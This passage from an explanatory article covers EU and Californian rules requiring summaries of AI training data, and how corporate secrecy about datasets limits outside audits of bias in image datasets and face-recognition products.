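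Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, including large image generators. Companies that have released such a model since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training data, and those with older models have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. On the Commission's form, companies must name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, with a lower requirement for small firms. Readers might learn that a model was trained on LAION's data, but companies don't have to state on the form who appears in the pictures.

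Since February 2025, the Act has also banned some software that infers people's race from their faces. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, which should allow audits that count people by perceived race.

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to post a summary of their training data online, including where the data came from, roughly how many items it contains, how they cleaned it and whether it includes personal information. Developers don't have to report on bias or on the race and gender of the people pictured. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

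Kamala Harris, then a US senator, cited *Gender Shades* in letters to federal agencies about face recognition, and several US cities restricted the technology in the following years. Such citations show that politicians knew about the audit, but not that it changed what they did. The disclosure laws also have other causes, mainly the dispute over whether companies may train models on copyrighted work.

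### Datasets that auditors cannot inspect

Even with full compliance, these disclosure rules wouldn't let outsiders repeat the audits of ImageNet or LAION-400M, because a summary doesn't contain the pictures and captions needed to measure association bias. LAION notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their training data private. Companies that let people download their models, such as Meta with Llama, also keep their training data private.

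Audits mostly affect dataset makers who make their data available for examination. Prabhu and Birhane criticize ImageNet but credit it with allowing outsiders to examine it, unlike "secretive and opaque datasets". A company can avoid criticism, and possibly having to withdraw a dataset, by keeping the data private.

This is partly why Birhane and colleagues argued in 2021 against withdrawing LAION-400M. They considered closing a dataset after an audit often counterproductive, because it does little about the underlying problems and makes them harder to study. Crawford and Paglen also want researchers to keep some access to withdrawn datasets, since models trained on them may still be in use. But leaving a dataset open to everyone exposes the people in it to further harm, and illegal images must be removed. As a compromise, LAION requires users of Re-LAION-5B to give their affiliation and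 accept conditions before downloading it.

Secrecy also limits what researchers can learn about how open datasets are used. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 public models but couldn't find out how many commercial systems had used ImageNet's old categories.

Outsiders can still test a company's product without seeing its training data, as Raji and Buolamwini did. IBM and Microsoft suggested that more varied data had helped reduce their error rates, but neither disclosed exactly what it had changed, so other developers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the data.
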